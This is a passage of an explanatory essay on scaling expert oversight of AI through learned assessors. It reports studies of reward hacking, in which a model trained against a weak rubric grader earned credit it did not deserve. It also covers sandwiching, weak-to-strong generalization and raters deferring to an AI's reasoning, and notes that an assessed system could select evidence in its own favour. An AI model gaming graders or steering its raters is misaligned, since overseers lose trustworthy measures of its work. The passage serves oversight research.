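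*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated two causes of this gap: a grader that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves things out. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just begun to earn credit for and calculated the share of that credit that all three panel models rejected.

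| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak grader, the system mostly learned to earn credit it didn't deserve. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria, close to the rate for the clinic's assessor.

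The mistakes were of three general kinds, in similar proportions. A grader gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, accepted something the answer only implied, or accepted a related but less specific statement. Both graders made all three kinds, but the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

Even with the strong grader, training produced medical answers that the panel usually preferred only when it judged them by the rubric. The panel preferred the trained system's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained system's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

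The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% went to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided something. HealthBench's rubrics miss many planted errors because of similar gaps, and training can reinforce answers that exploit such gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one system per set-up, and their panel consisted of models, which may share a bias towards short answers. Such a bias would be hard to blame for the loss of factual correctness, though.

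### Fresh ratings during training

The most direct remedy is to pause training, have physicians rate the AI's current answers, retrain the assessor on those ratings, and then resume training. An assessor loses accuracy on a new system's answers even when nobody optimises against it. Here the assessor's own errors change the answers, so ratings of earlier answers help little.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit. In reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a system to make high-scoring answers more likely, quality in their experiments followed *d*(α − β ln *d*). If the developer divides the same total distance into *k* equal rounds and renews the reward model before each one, quality becomes

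$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

The gain depends on the logarithm of *k*, so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to 16. Fresh ratings also don't remove the loss from random error in the best-of-16 example, because a new assessor makes random errors too. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the researchers didn't test it.

If the clinic paused four times and two physicians rated 200 new answers each time, the ratings would take 160 hours. The clinic should keep some of these ratings out of the retraining and use them to check whether quality is still rising. Otherwise it can't tell when to stop, because the assessor's scores will probably keep improving even after quality stops rising.

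Collecting many more ratings before training begins is a poor substitute. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the improvement that a fixed set of comparisons can support. With *M* comparisons and an allowed divergence of *K*, the limit grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

If *K* is large enough not to matter, going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 raises this limit by less than 4%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality followed the predicted curve closely, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. These experiments again used a large reward model in place of people. The result also covers only comparisons chosen in advance, not new ratings collected during training.

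Other remedies need less expert time. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so that the system never faces quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect the peak without using a grader. They had the system write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. That gap narrowed as the system improved, and in every run it was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. But the panel's score was also based on the rubric, so this method can't detect damage that the rubric doesn't cover.

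### Four premises about stronger systems

All these remedies assume that an expert can recognise a good answer. If the AI's work becomes too difficult for the experts, more of their ratings may not help. The argument that assessors can relieve the expert bottleneck even then has four premises:

1. Experts judge the work they rate correctly.
2. The assessor learns the experts' standard and not their habits.
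3. That standard still works on harder tasks than the ones the experts rated.
4. Someone can check the assessor's verdicts on those harder tasks.

The clinic mostly doesn't need the last two, because its physicians can judge patient answers themselves whenever they have time. But a laboratory that wants to supervise an AI's original research needs all four.

### Can people judge work that is beyond them?

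Physicians as a group can approve bad advice, as they did with beta blockers before surgery. When work is beyond every expert, nobody has the correct verdicts, so researchers can't measure how often the experts are wrong. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the AI knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and researchers then check the results against the experts' answers.

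Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in 2022. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects, and another answered questions about a long story with five minutes for each. Participants could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
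| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

Participants working with the model did better than the participants or the model alone. They learned to ask for single facts, start new conversations to test whether the model would give the same answer, and distrust long chains of reasoning. But they also accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When the researchers combined the participants' votes on the exam questions, the combined votes gave 99% confidence to 84 answers, but only 81% of those were correct.

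The test was also easier than the real problem. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their methods worked. The results come from eight people, because the researchers excluded the best participant in each group, who did better alone than the model did.

The assumption that experts judge correctly holds best for work they already understand. When people lack that understanding, their confidence is a poor guide to which of their ratings an assessor should learn from.

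### Learning the standard or the habits

The law professors' grades followed the length of an answer as well as its legal content, so an assessor trained on them could learn either. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model in place of the expert to label examples, which it did with many mistakes, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger model could learn to copy the labels, including the mistakes, or it could learn the intended task and become more accurate than the small model.

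"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measured the "performance gap recovered", which is the student's gain over the teacher's accuracy as a fraction of the gain it would make if trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the student scores 75% but would score 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for keeping its confident answers even where they conflicted with the teacher's labels. So a student can do better than the labels it was trained on, at least when it already has most of the relevant knowledge.

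Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer is an assessor's job, and on this task the students recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors may also be easier to copy than a small model's. A large model is trained on a great deal of human writing and may predict a physician's mistake as easily as her correct judgement. The evidence for this premise is therefore weakest for the task that matters here.

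### Extending the standard to harder work

Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on weaker models' answers do worse on stronger models' answers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested whether repeated expert feedback can correct such losses on tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. A second copy of each model served as its assessor, and a stronger Claude model stood in for the expert.

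Ye and Benton first trained each system directly on the expert's scores. This raised the scores by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the research plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert ratings. They then measured how much of that improvement they could recover when the assessor supplied the scores and the expert gave only occasional written feedback.

| How the assessor used expert feedback | Stories | Research plans |
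|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| In its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer ratings | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Through fine-tuning | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Putting the feedback in the prompt didn't help with the research plans, and it stopped helping with the stories after the first round. Fine-tuning worked much better, but only when the training data included the expert's reasons. An assessor trained on the scores alone failed within 200 training steps of every update, even with the largest set of ratings. One trained on the written comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. For the clinic, this is another argument for recording the physicians' reasons.

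The savings are large, but fine-tuning still takes a lot of expert time. The method that needed the fewest ratings used 3,000 to start and 1,500 more in each round. At six minutes each, that is 300 hours of a physician's time before training begins and 150 hours per round, not counting time spent writing comments.

The experiment also doesn't test the kind of harder work the premise is about, because the "expert" was stronger than the system it supervised and could judge every output. The study therefore shows how to use scarce expert judgement sparingly. The assessor's agreement with the expert declined as training went on, and the method worked because the expert could correct it. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

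### When nobody has checked the result

Mathematicians don't have to trust a model, or any assessor, about a proof that a computer program can verify. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many of them include proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI says that the other results, which lack this guarantee, could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

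Suppose 200 of the manuscripts had no formal proof, and a specialist needed a week to check each one. Checking them all would take 200 weeks of specialist time, if enough specialists in the right fields were available. An assessor trained on mathematicians' past verdicts could suggest which manuscripts to read first. It couldn't settle whether a new proof is correct, because the proof might contain a kind of mistake that no mathematician in its training data had caught.

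Most professional work is more like the unformalised manuscripts. Software can check a dose against a limit or confirm that a cited case exists, but it can't prove that a patient received good advice. For such work, the premise that the assessor can still be checked holds only if people can check it.

### Giving experts AI help

People may be able to check more with help. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two ways to combine people with AI. In rater assistance, an AI helps a person judge, for instance by pointing out flaws. In hybridisation, the person and the AI judge separately, and a rule determines whose verdict is used.

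Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared how well crowd workers and an AI fact-checker judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They scored both against labels from more careful human raters. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the crowd workers' majority verdict on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers. Using the workers' verdicts on those 280 and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

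The researchers then gave workers different amounts of help on the uncertain sentences. When workers saw only the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of these sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which was better than either the AI or the workers achieved alone.

Showing workers more of the AI's work, including its reasoning and verdict, didn't help, because they began to defer to it. They got 86% right instead of 71% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than workers with no help on sentences it had misjudged, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Workers who saw only quotations did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Bridgers (2024) had warned in *Scalable Oversight* that a higher average can hide this kind of harm, so a developer has to look separately at the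 cases where the assistant is wrong.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a persuasive explanation leads raters to defer to the assistant every time. They would still sign each verdict but add nothing to it, so an assessor trained on those verdicts would learn the assistant's judgement rather than the experts'.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, the workers' individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences. Experts are more like the practised workers, so the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may not transfer to them. The study also used sentences that careful people could check, so it doesn't show whether assistance works on sentences that nobody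 can check.

The results suggest showing physicians in the clinic the relevant guideline passages but no verdict. The passages should come from a source other than the system under assessment, because that system could learn to select evidence in its own favour.

In the comments on the post by Bridgers and colleagues, a reader objected that people are too inconsistent to serve as the standard, and that an AI that could accurately predict a committee's verdict would make the meeting unnecessary. Bridgers replied that some human input would still be needed to check whether the prediction was accurate, and that values change over time. The reply is sound because, even if an assessor were perfect, nobody could know that it was, or that it had stayed so, without fresh verdicts.

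### Whether AI help erodes skill

Long use of AI could also make experts worse at judging without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of the 648 after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

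This is a large drop for experienced doctors in so short a time, and lost skill may not be the whole explanation. The study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used the AI. The centres also performed many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced. This suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

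Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from judging a written answer. The crowd workers in the fact-checking study improved as a group over time, even though they did most of their work between the first and last rounds with AI help. But each worked for at most three hours in a round, which is too little to show the effects of relying on AI for years.

The clinic can find out whether its own physicians are losing their skill at finding errors. Once a year, a pharmacist could plant errors in 60 answers, as in the test of the assessor, and the physicians could look for them without help. If they catch fewer each year, the clinic should have them rate more answers unaided before it trains another assessor on their judgement.
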